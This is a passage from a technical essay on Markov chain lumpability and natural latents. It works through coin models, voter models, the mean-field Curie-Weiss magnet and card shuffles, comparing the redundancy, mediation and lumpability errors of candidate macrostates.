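The chance of choosing a head and getting tails is N/2,000, and the chance of choosing a tail and getting heads is (1,000 − N)/2,000. Neither depends on which coins show heads, so N is strongly lumpable. N is also a good predictor of its own next value. Its entropy at stationarity is 6.0 bits, but knowing its present value leaves only about 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the next. Rosas and colleagues point out that, as a result, somebody who wants to control how many gas molecules are in a chamber doesn't need to know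 which ones they are.

We could read the lumpability of N directly from the transition probabilities, but there is a more general reason for it. The dynamics treat all the coins alike, so relabelling the coins leaves the probabilities unchanged. If σ is a permutation of the coins, then P(x → y) = P(σx → σy) for all microstates x and y. Any two microstates with the same number of heads differ only by such a permutation, and a permutation never moves a microstate out of its block. For any block B, therefore,

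P(σx → B) = Σ P(σx → σy) = Σ P(x → y) = P(x → B),

where both sums run over the microstates y in B. All microstates in a block have the same total probability of moving into B, which is the definition of strong lumpability.

Banisch and Lima (2012), in *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks*, prove this for agents who copy one another's opinions. *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* states it for any transition matrix with a symmetry, so the system doesn't need parts. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, illustrate the theorem with the weather in the Land of Oz, where rain and snow are each followed by sun with probability 1/4. Swapping rain and snow leaves the transition probabilities unchanged, so we can merge them into "bad weather".

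Symmetry explains why lumpable macrostates turn up in physics. For a fixed grouping of microstates, a chain with randomly drawn transition probabilities is almost surely not lumpable, as Geiger (2022) notes in *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains*. But physical models often have interchangeable parts. The symmetry argument holds even when those parts aren't independent, as with interacting spins whose energy depends only on how many point up.

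However, the symmetry must be complete. Banisch and Lima consider three agents, each of whom may copy a neighbour, and cut the link between agents 2 and 3. If agent 1 is the only dissenter, it can copy either of the others. If agent 2 or 3 is the only dissenter, it can copy only agent 1, so consensus at the next step is half as likely. All three cases have the same number of agents holding each opinion but not the same chance of consensus, so that number is no longer lumpable.

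### Half the coins say little about the total

Suppose we have seen some of the 1,000 fair coins, and m remain hidden. Our uncertainty about N is then exactly our uncertainty about the number of heads among the hidden coins. Unless m is very small, this is close to

½ log2(πem/2) bits.

With all 1,000 coins hidden, the uncertainty about the macrostate is 6.03 bits. With half of them hidden, it is 5.53 bits, so the redundancy error over two halves is about 5.5 bits. Seeing half the coins removes only half a bit because the uncertainty grows with the logarithm of the number hidden. With 100 hidden, 4.4 bits remain, with ten hidden, 2.7 bits, and with one hidden, exactly 1 bit.

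Weak redundancy therefore nearly holds if each coin is a part. Together, all but one of the coins supply 5 of the 6 bits, and with a million coins they would supply 10 of about 11. As the number of coins grows, the error stays at 1 bit but becomes a smaller share of the entropy.

Mediation fails much more clearly. The two halves are independent until we condition on N. Given N, the number of heads in the first half still varies with a standard deviation of about 8, which amounts to 5.0 bits of uncertainty. Seeing the second half removes all of that uncertainty, because the two counts have to add up to N. So

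I(half 1; half 2 | N) ≈ 5.0 bits,

compared with zero bits without conditioning. The short identity agrees: 5.53 + 5.53 = 6.03 + 5.03.

If each coin is its own part, the exact count also fails mediation, as it did for the coin of unknown bias. The single bit that keeps weak redundancy from being exact also makes each coin depend on the others once N is known. So nearly satisfying weak redundancy, measured as a share of the entropy, does not indicate whether mediation holds.

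The symmetry that makes N lumpable also explains this failure. It makes all arrangements with the same number of heads equally likely at stationarity, so the parts are generally not independent given the number of heads.

We can satisfy the mediation condition by recording the two halves' counts separately. The pair (N_1, N_2) is also strongly lumpable, because the dynamics still treat the coins within each half alike. Given both counts, the arrangements of the two halves are independent, so the mediation error drops to zero. The redundancy error stays at 5.5 bits, because each half determines its own count but gives no information about the other's.

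Some models need this repair. Atay and colleagues describe two communities of 50 agents, with strong links within each community and weak links between them. Agents usually copy the agent they meet but sometimes take the opposite view. The total number of agents with a given opinion isn't lumpable, because the dynamics also depend on which community those agents belong to. The pair of community totals is lumpable, and by the same symmetry argument it mediates exactly between the communities at stationarity. But the pair is redundant only if each community determines the other's total. Refining a macrostate to make it lumpable can therefore add information that only one part carries, which violates redundancy.

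### The bias and the observed frequency

The count's failure is easy to overlook because the count resembles a die's bias, which Wentworth and Lorell treat as an approximate natural latent over two batches of rolls. The exact frequencies of the faces in all the rolls can be observed directly, unlike the bias, but they can't replace it as the latent because they are exact counts and fail for the same reason.

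The frequencies and the bias differ in their low-order digits. Their leading digits nearly agree and can be estimated from any large batch of rolls. Changing the outcome of any one roll would change the last digits of the frequencies but not those of the bias.

Adding the right amount of noise turns the frequencies back into a mediator. Suppose a coin's bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, and the coin is flipped 1,000 times. A value drawn from the probability distribution of the bias given all the flips has the same joint distribution with the flips as the true bias does, so it mediates between them exactly. For a nearly fair coin, this value typically differs from the observed frequency by about 0.016, or 16 heads in 1,000. That is enough noise to hide the contribution of any single flip.

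If the coins are known to be fair, N typically differs from 500 by only about 16, so a blur of 16 heads would hide nearly all the information in the count. All of N's variation comes from the randomness of the individual flips, and the halves share no unknown bias.

### Coins that copy one another

This suggests an objection to all three counterexamples. Independent parts share no information, so it may be unfair to expect each of them to record the same macrostate. Lumpable macrostates might satisfy the redundancy condition more often when the parts do share information.

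A small change to the coins tests this. Instead of being flipped again, the chosen coin copies another coin selected at random, except in an average of 2 updates out of every 1,001, when it is flipped fairly. Without those flips, this would be the voter model that Banisch and Lima study, and the coins would eventually become all heads or all tails and stay that way.

If h of the other 999 coins show heads, the chosen coin comes up heads with probability (h + 1)/1,001. A coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, has the same probability of landing heads after h heads in 999 flips. So each update redraws one coin from the distribution it would have, given the others, if all 1,000 were flips of such a coin. The stationary distribution is therefore that of 1,000 such flips. Every count of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, and the two halves share about 3.4 bits of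 information.

The dynamics still treat all the coins alike, so N is still strongly lumpable. But knowing one half leaves 5.6 bits of uncertainty about N, and conditioning on N increases the information the halves share from 3.4 bits to 4.6. For mediation, the count is therefore worse than no latent at all. The objection fails because a lumpable macrostate can be a poor summary of what the parts have in common, even when they have plenty in common.

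### Rounding the count

For the copying coins, unlike the independent ones, rounding the count removes the harmful digits and leaves useful information. The table compares four versions of the count, with the two halves as the parts and all errors in bits. The last column shows how much the exact count would improve a prediction of the rounded count one step later, when N is in a block at or next to 500.

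| Macrostate | Redundancy error | Mediation error | Lumpability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | 5.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Rounded to the nearest 50 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.058 |
| Rounded to the nearest 100 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.034 |
| Whether heads are in the majority | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.005 |

Rounding to the nearest 50 reduces the redundancy error to about a ninth of its previous size and the mediation error to about a fifteenth. With coarser rounding, the trade-off between the two errors returns.

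None of the rounded counts is exactly lumpable, and no other rounding would be either. Only one coin changes at each step, so N moves by at most one. If a block contains at least two neighbouring counts but not every possible count, the system can move into the next block from the count at that edge but not from the block's other counts. With rounding to the nearest 50, for example, the block around 500 runs from 475 to 524. The chance of leaving it at the next step is about 0.25 from 524 and zero from 500.

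The rounded count isn't even weakly lumpable. On average, the system leaves the block around 500 with a probability of about 0.01 per step. But if it has just entered the block, N must be at the edge, and the probability is 0.25. The previous block therefore helps predict the next one at stationarity. By Kemeny and Snell's theorem, no other starting distribution can make the rounded count Markov.

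Atay and colleagues also find that a macrostate acquires a memory when it ignores a system's symmetries. They show that the information in the last column of the table is an upper bound on how much the macrostate's past can improve a prediction made from its present value. When they calculated both quantities for the two communities, the information from the microstate exceeded the memory they measured over one or two past steps, as the bound requires. Both were zero when links between the communities were as strong as links within them.

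We can coarsen the count without losing lumpability, but this doesn't necessarily remove the low-order digits that neither half reveals. The copying coins have a second symmetry, because turning all of them over leaves the dynamics unchanged. We can therefore merge each count N with 1,000 − N and keep strong lumpability, which reduces the number of macrostates from 1,001 to 501. The merged macrostate still distinguishes 498 heads from 499. It loses only the information about which side is in the majority, which we could usually infer from either half.

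The conflict also depends on how fast the coins change. If we flip all 1,000 fair coins again at every step, the next count doesn't depend on the present one, so every rounding is strongly lumpable. But knowing the present rounded count then doesn't help predict future ones.

With one update per step, the loss of lumpability is small in absolute terms. For the block around 500, knowing the exact count would reduce uncertainty about the next rounded count by only 0.058 bits. But the total uncertainty is only 0.09 bits, so this is a reduction of nearly two-thirds. The rounded count is easy to predict mostly because it rarely changes, and its current value is much less useful for predicting when a change will happen.

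## A worked case: the mean-field magnet

The Curie-Weiss model is a simple model of a magnet with one adjustable coupling. Depending on the coupling, its spins can be anywhere from completely independent to nearly all aligned. The total magnetisation is exactly lumpable at every value of the coupling, but whether the magnet has a useful natural latent depends on that value.

### The model and its magnetisation

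The magnet has n spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), and every spin interacts equally with every other. Physicists call such a model mean-field because each spin responds only to the average of the rest. The total magnetisation M is the sum of all the spins. It carries the same information as the number of heads N among n coins, since M = 2N − n. At equilibrium, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to

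exp(b M² / 2n),

where b is the strength of the coupling relative to the temperature. Cooling the magnet raises b, and at b = 0 the spins are independent fair coins. Kirsch (2019), in *The Curie-Weiss model*, notes that the same distribution also serves as a model of voters who tend to vote like the rest of their constituency.

Under Glauber dynamics, each step picks one spin at random and redraws it from its equilibrium distribution given all the others. If the others add up to S, the new spin points up with probability ½(1 + tanh(bS/n)). For a spin that was down, S is M + 1, and for one that was up, it is M − 1. The step therefore has the following probabilities, which Levin, Luczak and Peres (2007), in *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, use to study M as a chain of its own:

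M rises by 2: (n − M)/2n × ½(1 + tanh(b(M + 1)/n))

M falls by 2: (n + M)/2n × ½(1 − tanh(b(M − 1)/n))

The fractions at the front are the chances of picking a down spin and an up spin. Neither line depends on which spins are up, so M is strongly lumpable at every b, as expected from the symmetry between the spins. The full dynamics are also reversible, meaning that a recording made at equilibrium has the same statistics played forwards or backwards. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) proves that strong lumpability always preserves reversibility, so M is reversible too.

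### Below, at and above b = 1

On average, one step changes the magnetisation per spin, x = M/n, by about (tanh(bx) − x)/n. If b is at most 1, this average change always moves x towards zero. If b is above 1, zero is unstable, and x settles near m or −m, where m is the positive solution of m = tanh(bm). At b = 1.5, m is 0.859, so about 929 of 1,000 spins point the same way.

Kirsch proves that for b below 1, the equilibrium distribution of M is approximately normal with variance n/(1 − b) when n is large. With 1,000 spins at b = 0.5, the standard deviation of M is about 45, compared with 32 for independent spins. At b = 1 the fluctuations grow as n^(3/4) instead of n^(1/2) and are no longer normal. Above b = 1 the distribution has two equal peaks, one for each direction, which physicists call the two phases.

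The magnet's mixing time, the number of steps after which its distribution is close to equilibrium from any starting arrangement, also depends on b. Levin and colleagues proved that for b below 1 it is about n ln(n) / (2(1 − b)) steps. For 1,000 spins at b = 0.5, this is about 6,900 steps, or about seven updates per spin. They also proved that the mixing time grows as n^(3/2) at b = 1 and at least exponentially in n for b above 1.

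*The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (Ding, Lubetzky and Peres, 2008) shows that the critical behaviour in between extends over a range of b about 1/√n wide, or roughly 0.03 for 1,000 spins. Below that range, M and the full chain have the same slowest rate of relaxation, so no other property of the magnet takes longer to settle than M.

Above the range, their formula for the mixing time simplifies to the order of

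n/(b − 1) × exp(n ∫ (bx − artanh x) dx),

with the integral taken from 0 to m. At b = 1.5 the integral is 0.115, so for 1,000 spins the exponential is about 10^50 and the mixing time is of the order of 10^53 steps. Doubling the number of spins squares the exponential. The magnet is slow because M can change sign only by passing through values near zero, which are extremely improbable.

Levin and colleagues modified the dynamics so that whenever M would become negative, all the spins flip to keep M positive. The mixing time then drops back to the order of n log n. So above b = 1, the magnet quickly loses all information about its starting arrangement except the sign of M.

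A weak external field that favours one direction makes the other phase metastable, meaning that it lasts a long time but not forever. *Metastability for Glauber dynamics on the complete graph with coupling disorder* (2021) restates the result that, for large n, the time the magnet takes to escape this phase is exponentially distributed. The time already spent in the phase is therefore almost no help in predicting when the magnet will leave it.

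### What two halves have in common

Now take two halves of the magnet as the parts, with 500 spins in each. We can find out what they share by rewriting the equilibrium distribution with an extra variable y:

exp(bM²/2n) ∝ ∫ exp(−nby²/2) exp(byM) dy.

Because M is a sum, exp(byM) is a product with one factor for each spin. For a fixed y, the spins are therefore independent, each with mean tanh(by). We can treat y as a random magnetic field that acts on all the spins at once and replaces their influence on one another. Kirsch uses this rewriting, called the Hubbard-Stratonovich transform, to prove the results about M.

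It works only because the interaction favors aligned spins. If b were negative, the exponent would have the wrong sign and the field would not be real-valued. *Statistical mechanical systems on complete graphs, infinite exchangeability, finite extensions* extends the result to mean-field magnets whose spins can point in more than two directions, but also gives examples in which an interaction that favors alignment isn't enough.

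Let s² = 1 − m² be the variance of a single spin within one phase, so that s² = 1 below b = 1, where m is zero. For large n, the field is approximately normal around its most likely value, with variance 1/(nb(1 − bs²)). The total of each half then varies for two reasons:

- The field changes the mean of every spin, which contributes a variance of nbs⁴/(4(1 − bs²)) and affects both halves equally.
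- The spins vary independently around that mean, which contributes ns²/2 to each half separately.

The correlation r between the halves is the field's share of the variance:

r = bs² / (2 − bs²).

Two normal variables with correlation r share −½ log2(1 − r²) bits. At b = 0.5, r is 1/3 and the halves share 0.085 bits. At b = 1.5, s² is 0.263 and r is 0.25, so the halves share 0.045 bits within a phase. They also share the direction, which adds 1 bit and brings the total to 1.045 bits.

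*Two Groups in a Curie-Weiss Model* (Kirsch and Toth, 2017) derives the covariance for two groups of spins, which gives the same r below b = 1. *Finite-temperature mutual information in a simple phase transition* (Wilms, Vidal and colleagues, 2011) calculates the shared information directly from the entropies and obtains the same formula.

Neither r nor the shared information depends on n, so the halves share 0.045 bits within a phase however large the magnet is. In a larger magnet, the field varies less but acts on more spins, so its effect on each half's total grows as √n, as fast as the independent noise.

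The exception is b = 1, where Wilms and colleagues found that the shared information grows as ¼ log2 n. The fluctuations common to both halves are of size n^(3/4), while the independent noise in each half is of size n^(1/2). Each half therefore resolves about n^(1/4) levels of the common magnetisation, and making the magnet 16 times larger adds one bit of shared information.

### Magnetisation, direction and field as latents

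The table gives the errors, in bits, of three candidate latents (M, its sign, and the field y) and of a constant for comparison. The errors are for two halves of 1,000 spins and use the normal approximation.

| Latent | Redundancy, b = 0.5 | Mediation, b = 0.5 | Redundancy, b = 1.5 | Mediation, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.085 | 0 | 1.045 |
| M | 5.7 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Sign of M | 0.59 | 0.27 | near 0 | 0.045 |
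| Field y | 0.21* | 0 | 0.16* | 0 |

*Information that one half adds about the field when the other half is already known.

M fails both conditions at both couplings, for the same reason the number of heads does. Given M, all arrangements with that magnetisation are equally likely whatever the value of b, so the mediation error at b = 0.5 is 5.0 bits, the same as for independent coins. The error is smaller at b = 1.5 only because there are about 71 minority spins instead of about 500, and so fewer ways to divide them between the halves. Quadrupling the number of spins adds about one bit to the error at either coupling.

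The sign of M behaves very differently above and below b = 1. At b = 1.5, we can infer the sign almost perfectly from either half of the spins. We could get it wrong only if that half's magnetisation were close to zero, which is so improbable that the redundancy error is below 10^−45 bits. Even a single spin leaves only 0.37 bits of uncertainty about the sign. Conditioning on the sign reduces the mutual information between the halves from 1.045 bits to 0.045 bits.

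At b = 0.5, by contrast, M usually lies within 45 of zero, and its sign depends heavily on the independent noise in both halves. Knowing one half still leaves 0.59 bits of uncertainty about the sign. Conditioning on the sign also raises the mutual information between the halves from 0.085 to 0.27 bits. A constant is a better latent because it is perfectly redundant and leaves the mutual information at 0.085 bits.

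The field y mediates exactly at every b, because the spins are independent given y. Given the spins, y is normally distributed around M/n with a standard deviation of 1/√(nb). At b = 1.5, this is equivalent to adding noise to M with a standard deviation of about 26, which is the change in M from flipping 13 spins. As with the coin of unknown bias, this noise is enough to hide the contribution of any single spin.

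But the field is redundant only to finite precision. At b = 1.5, seeing one half determines y to within a standard deviation of 0.029, and seeing both reduces this to 0.026. The second half therefore adds ½ log2(1 + r) = 0.16 bits of information about y. In the Gaussian approximation, this is the lowest redundancy error that an exact mediator between the halves can have. Under the stricter, deterministic definition, the redundancy error is infinite, as it is for the exact bias of a coin. Rounding y would make it more redundant, but the coarsest useful rounding keeps only its sign, which almost always agrees with the sign of M.

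The direction therefore becomes a better latent as b increases. Once we know the direction, the halves of a large magnet still share 0.48 bits at b = 1.1, but only 0.006 bits at b = 2. Close to the critical coupling, the common fluctuations within each phase are large, and the direction doesn't account for them.

We can also reduce the remainder by choosing smaller parts. If we take two separate groups of 50 spins from the magnet of 1,000 at b = 1.5, they share only about 0.0007 bits given the direction, because the noise within each group is now much larger relative to the effect of fluctuations in the field. But 50 spins are still enough to identify the direction, with a redundancy error below 10^−12 bits. As the magnet grows, the mediation error tends to zero if the groups become a vanishing fraction of it. So the remainder of 0.045 bits comes partly from dividing the whole magnet in two.

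### The lumpable variable is not the natural latent

M is exactly lumpable on both sides of the critical coupling, b = 1, but the best simple latent is a constant below it and the direction above it. Above b = 1, M determines the direction but also contains several bits of detail that cannot be recovered from either half alone. This detail makes M a poor natural latent, yet any strongly lumpable macrostate that records the direction has to keep all of it. The direction can change at the next step only from the two values of M on either side of where its sign changes, so each of those values needs its own block. The values next to them then need their own blocks too, and so on.

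The direction alone isn't exactly lumpable. Suppose n is even and we count M = 0 as up. From M = 0, the next step makes M negative with probability about 0.25, but from M = 858 it can't, so two arrangements with the same direction have different chances of changing it. The direction isn't weakly lumpable either, for the same reason as the rounded count, because a magnet that has just changed direction is much more likely to change back.

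At b = 1.5 this failure hardly affects the average prediction, because M is almost never near zero. Knowing every spin would reduce the uncertainty about the next direction by less than 10^−45 bits. But the direction is still only approximately lumpable, and its lumpability depends on slow switching, whereas that of M doesn't.

As with the copying coins, we can merge M with −M and keep strong lumpability. The resulting macrostate, |M|, is simpler but contains no information about the direction.

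The magnet's energy is one example, since it is proportional to −M². Rosas and colleagues show that under Glauber dynamics, the current energy predicts future energy as well as the full arrangement of spins does. They attribute this to energy being unchanged when the spins are permuted. For this magnet, the argument also needs the symmetry between up and down, because permutation symmetry alone makes M lumpable but doesn't guarantee that M and −M have the same chance of moving to each energy.

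An external field also separates the two properties. Suppose a field favours the up direction and is just over 1% as strong as the pull that the other spins exert on each spin at b = 1.5. In a magnet of 1,000 spins, this makes the up phase about 10^11 times as likely as the down phase. The direction is then almost certain at equilibrium, so it has almost no entropy and is no better than a constant. M is still exactly lumpable, because the field acts equally on every spin.

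Removing some of the connections has the opposite effect. Den Hollander and Jovanovski (2019), in *Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph*, keep each connection with a fixed probability p. The number of neighbours varies from spin to spin, so M is no longer Markov. But when the coupling is strong enough, the magnet still has two phases. With a weak external field, the time to cross between them has the same exponential growth rate as in a fully connected magnet with p times the interaction strength. The direction can therefore remain a good approximate latent even when the magnet is no longer exactly lumpable.

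### Magnets with short-range forces

The Curie-Weiss model is a simplified version of the Ising model, in which each spin interacts only with its nearest neighbours on a grid. Wentworth and Lorell use the two-dimensional Ising model as an example of natural latents. When the coupling is weak, distant regions are nearly independent, so a constant can serve as the natural latent. Above the critical coupling, most spins point in the same direction, which can be inferred from any sufficiently large region. Given that direction, distant regions are again nearly independent.

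Wentworth and Lorell generalize this pattern, which also appears in the mean-field magnet. They regard a phase change as a change in which variable is the natural latent, not just a change in its value. When the magnet cools through b = 1, the natural latent changes from a constant to the direction of magnetization. A later change from up to down changes only the latent's value.

In the mean-field magnet, every spin is equally close to every other, so the two halves can't be moved apart. On a grid, the influence of a local fluctuation fades with distance, so leaving a wider gap between two regions reduces the information they share given the direction. Neighbouring regions still share information given the direction because spins along their common boundary interact directly. If every spin is its own part, the direction doesn't mediate between neighbours, even in a very large magnet.

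The thesis *Mutual information in interacting spin systems* (2013) found a corresponding difference in how much information the parts share near the phase transition. In fully connected magnets, the shared information grows without limit at a continuous transition. On a two-dimensional grid, its rate of change with temperature diverges instead, and the shared information peaks slightly above the critical temperature.

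M is not lumpable on the grid, because arrangements with the same M can differ greatly in how likely M is to change at the next step. A chequerboard of up and down spins has M = 0, and so does a grid with one half up and the other half down. At a coupling of 0.5, just above the critical value of 0.44 for a square grid, a selected spin in the chequerboard flips with probability 0.98, because all four neighbours oppose it. A selected spin inside either half of the divided grid flips with probability 0.02.

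We could still use M as an approximate macrostate by averaging over all the arrangements in a block. *Mean-Field Approximation of Dynamics on Networks* (Ward, Timár and Simon, 2025) constructs such approximations for a broad class of models by averaging the transition rates and treating the result as a Markov chain. The method can also retain some of the network's structure by counting the spins in several groups separately. But the averaged chain is a new model, and its probabilities generally drift away from the original's.

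## Mediation over time: what a lumpable macrostate screens off

If the parts are X_t and X_{t+k}, the whole microstates at two moments, each part determines its own macrostate, which removes the difficulty that ruled out the number of heads and the magnetisation. Z_t mediates if it screens X_t off from X_{t+k}, meaning that the two are independent given Z_t. Strong lumpability ensures that Z_t screens X_t off from later macrostates, but not necessarily from the detail in X_{t+k} that its macrostate leaves out.

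Since X_{t+k} determines Z_{t+k}, we can learn the later microstate in two stages, first its block and then its position within the block. The information gained in the two stages adds up:

I(X_t; X_{t+k} | Z_t) = I(X_t; Z_{t+k} | Z_t) + I(X_t; X_{t+k} | Z_t, Z_{t+k}).

The left side is the mediation error at lag k. On the right, the macroscopic term, I(X_t; Z_{t+k} | Z_t), measures how much the exact microstate would improve a prediction of the later macrostate. The microscopic term, I(X_t; X_{t+k} | Z_t, Z_{t+k}), measures how much the position within the present block reveals about the position within the later one. Neither term can be negative, so exact mediation requires both to be zero.

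Strong lumpability makes the macroscopic term zero at lag one and, applied step by step, at every longer lag. In *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups*, Crane, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2024) prove that X_t is independent of the entire sequence of later macrostates given Z_t. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) calls the lag-one condition weak informational closure. Its match with lumpability depends on Z having a one-step memory. Rosas and colleagues give counterexamples in both directions for macrostates with longer memories.

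Strong lumpability places no limit on the microscopic term. By contrast, the four-state chain by Geiger and Temmel that narrowly fails to be lumpable has a microscopic term of zero, because the present state gives no further information about the next state once the present and next blocks are known. The whole mediation error of 0.19 bits is therefore macroscopic.

### Two ways to shuffle a pack of cards

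Crane and colleagues study shuffles in which an observer sees only the top card. The microstate is the order of 52 cards, initially random, and the macrostate is the top card. In the random-to-top shuffle, each step picks a card at random and puts it on top. The next top card is equally likely to be any of the 52, whatever the present order, so the top card is strongly lumpable. But the other 51 cards keep their relative order, so successive orders share 219.9 bits, and the present top card accounts for only 5.6 of them. The mediation error is the remaining 214.3 bits, none of which is information about the next top card.

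The top-to-random shuffle instead moves the top card to a random position. Anyone who knows the full order can predict the next top card with probability 51/52, because it is usually the card that was second. Strong lumpability fails badly, with a macroscopic term of 5.6 bits. Yet the top card still follows a Markov chain. If the pack starts in a random order, past top cards give no information about the order of the cards below the present one, so, as Crane and colleagues put it, a card-counter gains nothing by memorising them.

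This second property is exact lumpability. The name is confusing, because it doesn't mean lumpability without error. A chain is exactly lumpable when the present macrostate screens past macrostates off from the present microstate, so that

I(Z_t; X_{t+k} | Z_{t+k}) = 0

at every lag. To distinguish the two, many authors call strong lumpability "ordinary". Romanello, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities*, describe the difference in terms of flows. Ordinary lumpability constrains the flows out of the states of a block, exact lumpability constrains the flows into them, and neither implies the other.

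Exact lumpability is closely related to the Pitman-Rogers condition. Let P be the transition matrix of the microstates and Q that of the macrostates, and let Λ be a matrix whose row for each block gives the probabilities of the microstates within it. The condition is

ΛP = QΛ.

The University of Utah's *Pitman-Rogers on Finite State Markov Chains* explains this by comparing two ways of generating the next microstate. We can use Λ to draw a microstate from the present block and then advance it one step, or advance the macrostate one step and then use Λ to draw a microstate from the new block. If both give the same distribution, and the initial microstate is also drawn from Λ, the macrostate is Markov. Exact lumpability guarantees only weak lumpability because of this condition on the initial microstate. The altered four-state table that illustrated weak lumpability is an example, with each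 row of Λ giving equal probability to the two states in a block.

Some papers define exact lumpability more narrowly than others. Romanello and colleagues require every state in a block to receive the same total flow from each block, which makes the states of a block equally probable at equilibrium. Crane and colleagues allow any stationary distribution. Under their definition, reversing a stationary chain exchanges strong and exact lumpability, as long as every state has positive probability. The two shuffles are an example, since each is the other in reverse. Under the narrower definition, reversal turns exact lumpability into strong lumpability but doesn't always turn strong lumpability into exact lumpability.

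In a reversible chain, X_t and X_{t+k} have the same joint distribution in either order. I(X_t; Z_{t+k} | Z_t) therefore equals I(Z_t; X_{t+k} | Z_{t+k}), so in the wider sense a macrostate is strongly lumpable if and only if it is exactly lumpable. The magnetisation of the mean-field magnet under Glauber dynamics is both, so once its current value is known, its past values don't help predict which spins are up now. The microscopic term can still be nonzero.

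### Identical rows

Z_t mediates fully at lag one when all microstates in the same block have identical rows in the transition matrix. In a stationary chain where every state has positive probability, this condition is also necessary. It implies strong lumpability, which requires only that microstates in the same block have equal probabilities of moving to each block. It also guarantees mediation at every longer lag, because X_t can affect later microstates only through X_{t+1}.

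Zhang and Wang (2018), in *Spectral State Compression of Markov Processes*, call such chains aggregatable and look for approximate versions in records of New York taxi trips. In an aggregatable chain, two pick-up points belong in the same block if their passengers go to the same destinations in the same proportions. Lumpability requires only that they go to the same groups of destinations in the same proportions.

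Three small chains show how the conditions differ. The first two come from *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (Michel and Siegle, 2024). Each cell lists the probabilities of moving to states 1, 2 and 3.

| Chain | Blocks | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly lumpable | {1, 2}, {3} | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
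| Exactly lumpable | {1}, {2, 3} | 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 4/9, 1/18, 1/2 |
| Identical rows | {1, 2}, {3} | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

In the strongly lumpable chain, states 1 and 2 both move to state 3 with probability 1/2, but only state 2 can stay where it is. Michel and Siegle show that no choice of Λ satisfies the Pitman-Rogers condition for these blocks. In the exactly lumpable chain, state 3 can move to state 1 but state 2 can't, so strong lumpability fails. The Pitman-Rogers condition holds with weights of 1/4 and 3/4 on states 2 and 3, because the chain enters those states in that ratio from every block.

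All the information that successive microstates share splits into four non-negative parts, by applying the chain rule to both microstates. At stationarity, the parts are as follows, in bits:

| Shared information | Strongly lumpable | Exactly lumpable | Identical rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present macrostate about next macrostate | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.044 |
| Added by present microstate about next macrostate | 0 | 0.131 | 0 |
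| Present macrostate about position in next block | 0.072 | 0 | 0.208 |
| Position in present block about position in next block | 0.091 | 0.072 | 0 |
| Total | 0.209 | 0.325 | 0.252 |
| Mediation error of Z_t | 0.091 | 0.203 | 0 |

The second and fourth rows make up the mediation error. In the chain with identical rows, most of the shared information concerns microscopic detail, but the present macrostate accounts for all of it. For example, if the system is in state 3, it can't move to state 1 next. Mediation can hold even when a macrostate predicts later microscopic detail, as long as knowing the present microstate wouldn't improve the prediction.

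Michel and Siegle also define a counterpart to identical rows, called deflatability. In a deflatable chain, the probabilities of the microstates within the next block don't depend on the current microstate. The later macrostate Z_{t+1}, rather than Z_t, screens successive microstates off from each other. If a chain is both deflatable and strongly lumpable, successive microstates share only the information that their macrostates share. Michel and Siegle call this combination aggregatable, a term Zhang and Wang use for a weaker condition.

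A method for choosing partitions has to decide which of these losses matter. Blöchl, Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Co-Clustering via Information-Theoretic Markov Aggregation*, use a cost with an adjustable weight β:

(1 − β) I(X_t; Z_{t+1} | Z_t) + β I(X_t; X_{t+1} | Z_{t+1}).

At β = 0 the objective is just the macroscopic term, so the top card in the random-to-top shuffle would score perfectly despite its mediation error of 214 bits. At β = 1 the objective is the mediation error of the later macrostate. No value of β gives the mediation error of the earlier macrostate, Z_t, although the two errors are equal for a reversible chain.

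### Forgetting the position within a block

Few physical macrostates have identical rows, because a microstate usually contains some information about the one before it. But the mediation error can't grow with the lag, since X_{t+k+1} depends on X_t only through X_{t+k}. The error may become small over many steps even if it is large over one.

For a strongly lumpable macrostate, only the microscopic term has to shrink. Two microstates in the same block lead to the same total probability for every block k steps later, so the resulting distributions can differ only in how that probability is divided within blocks. In the strongly lumpable three-state chain, the probability of being in state 1 after one step differs by 1/4 depending on whether the chain starts in state 1 or state 2. After two steps the difference is 1/16, and the mediation error falls from 0.091 bits to 0.0027 bits.

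The eigenvectors of the transition matrix separate the two kinds of memory. Zhang and Wang point out that a lumpable chain has eigenvectors that are constant on each block, but may have others that describe local dynamics within a block. The block-constant eigenvectors describe how the macrostate evolves. The macrostate mediates between distant times only if the contributions of the local eigenvectors die out, and how quickly that happens depends on their eigenvalues.

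In the random-to-top shuffle, the cards that haven't yet been picked stay at the bottom in their original order. With a 52-card deck, it takes 236 shuffles on average to pick every card at least once. After that, the deck's order depends only on when each card was last picked, not on the original order.

Some chains never lose information about their initial microstate. For example, rule 150 permutes the microstates of the 1,000-cell ring, so any later microstate determines the original one. From a random start, the microstate has 1,000 bits of entropy. The parity accounts for one of those bits, so its mediation error is 999 bits at every lag.

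### Wentworth's six-state chain

Mediation is trivial once the later microstate is independent of the earlier one, because even a constant then mediates. The useful case is a chain whose later microstate still depends on the block it started in, but not on its starting position within that block. Wentworth illustrated this with a chain of six states, grouped by their long-run behaviour into {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. From state 1, the system can stay or move to state 2 or 5. State 5 usually leads to state 6, and state 6 always leads back to state 5. Wentworth gave no transition probabilities, so the values below are illustrative, as are the moves within {2, 3, 4}.

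| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to 5 | to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
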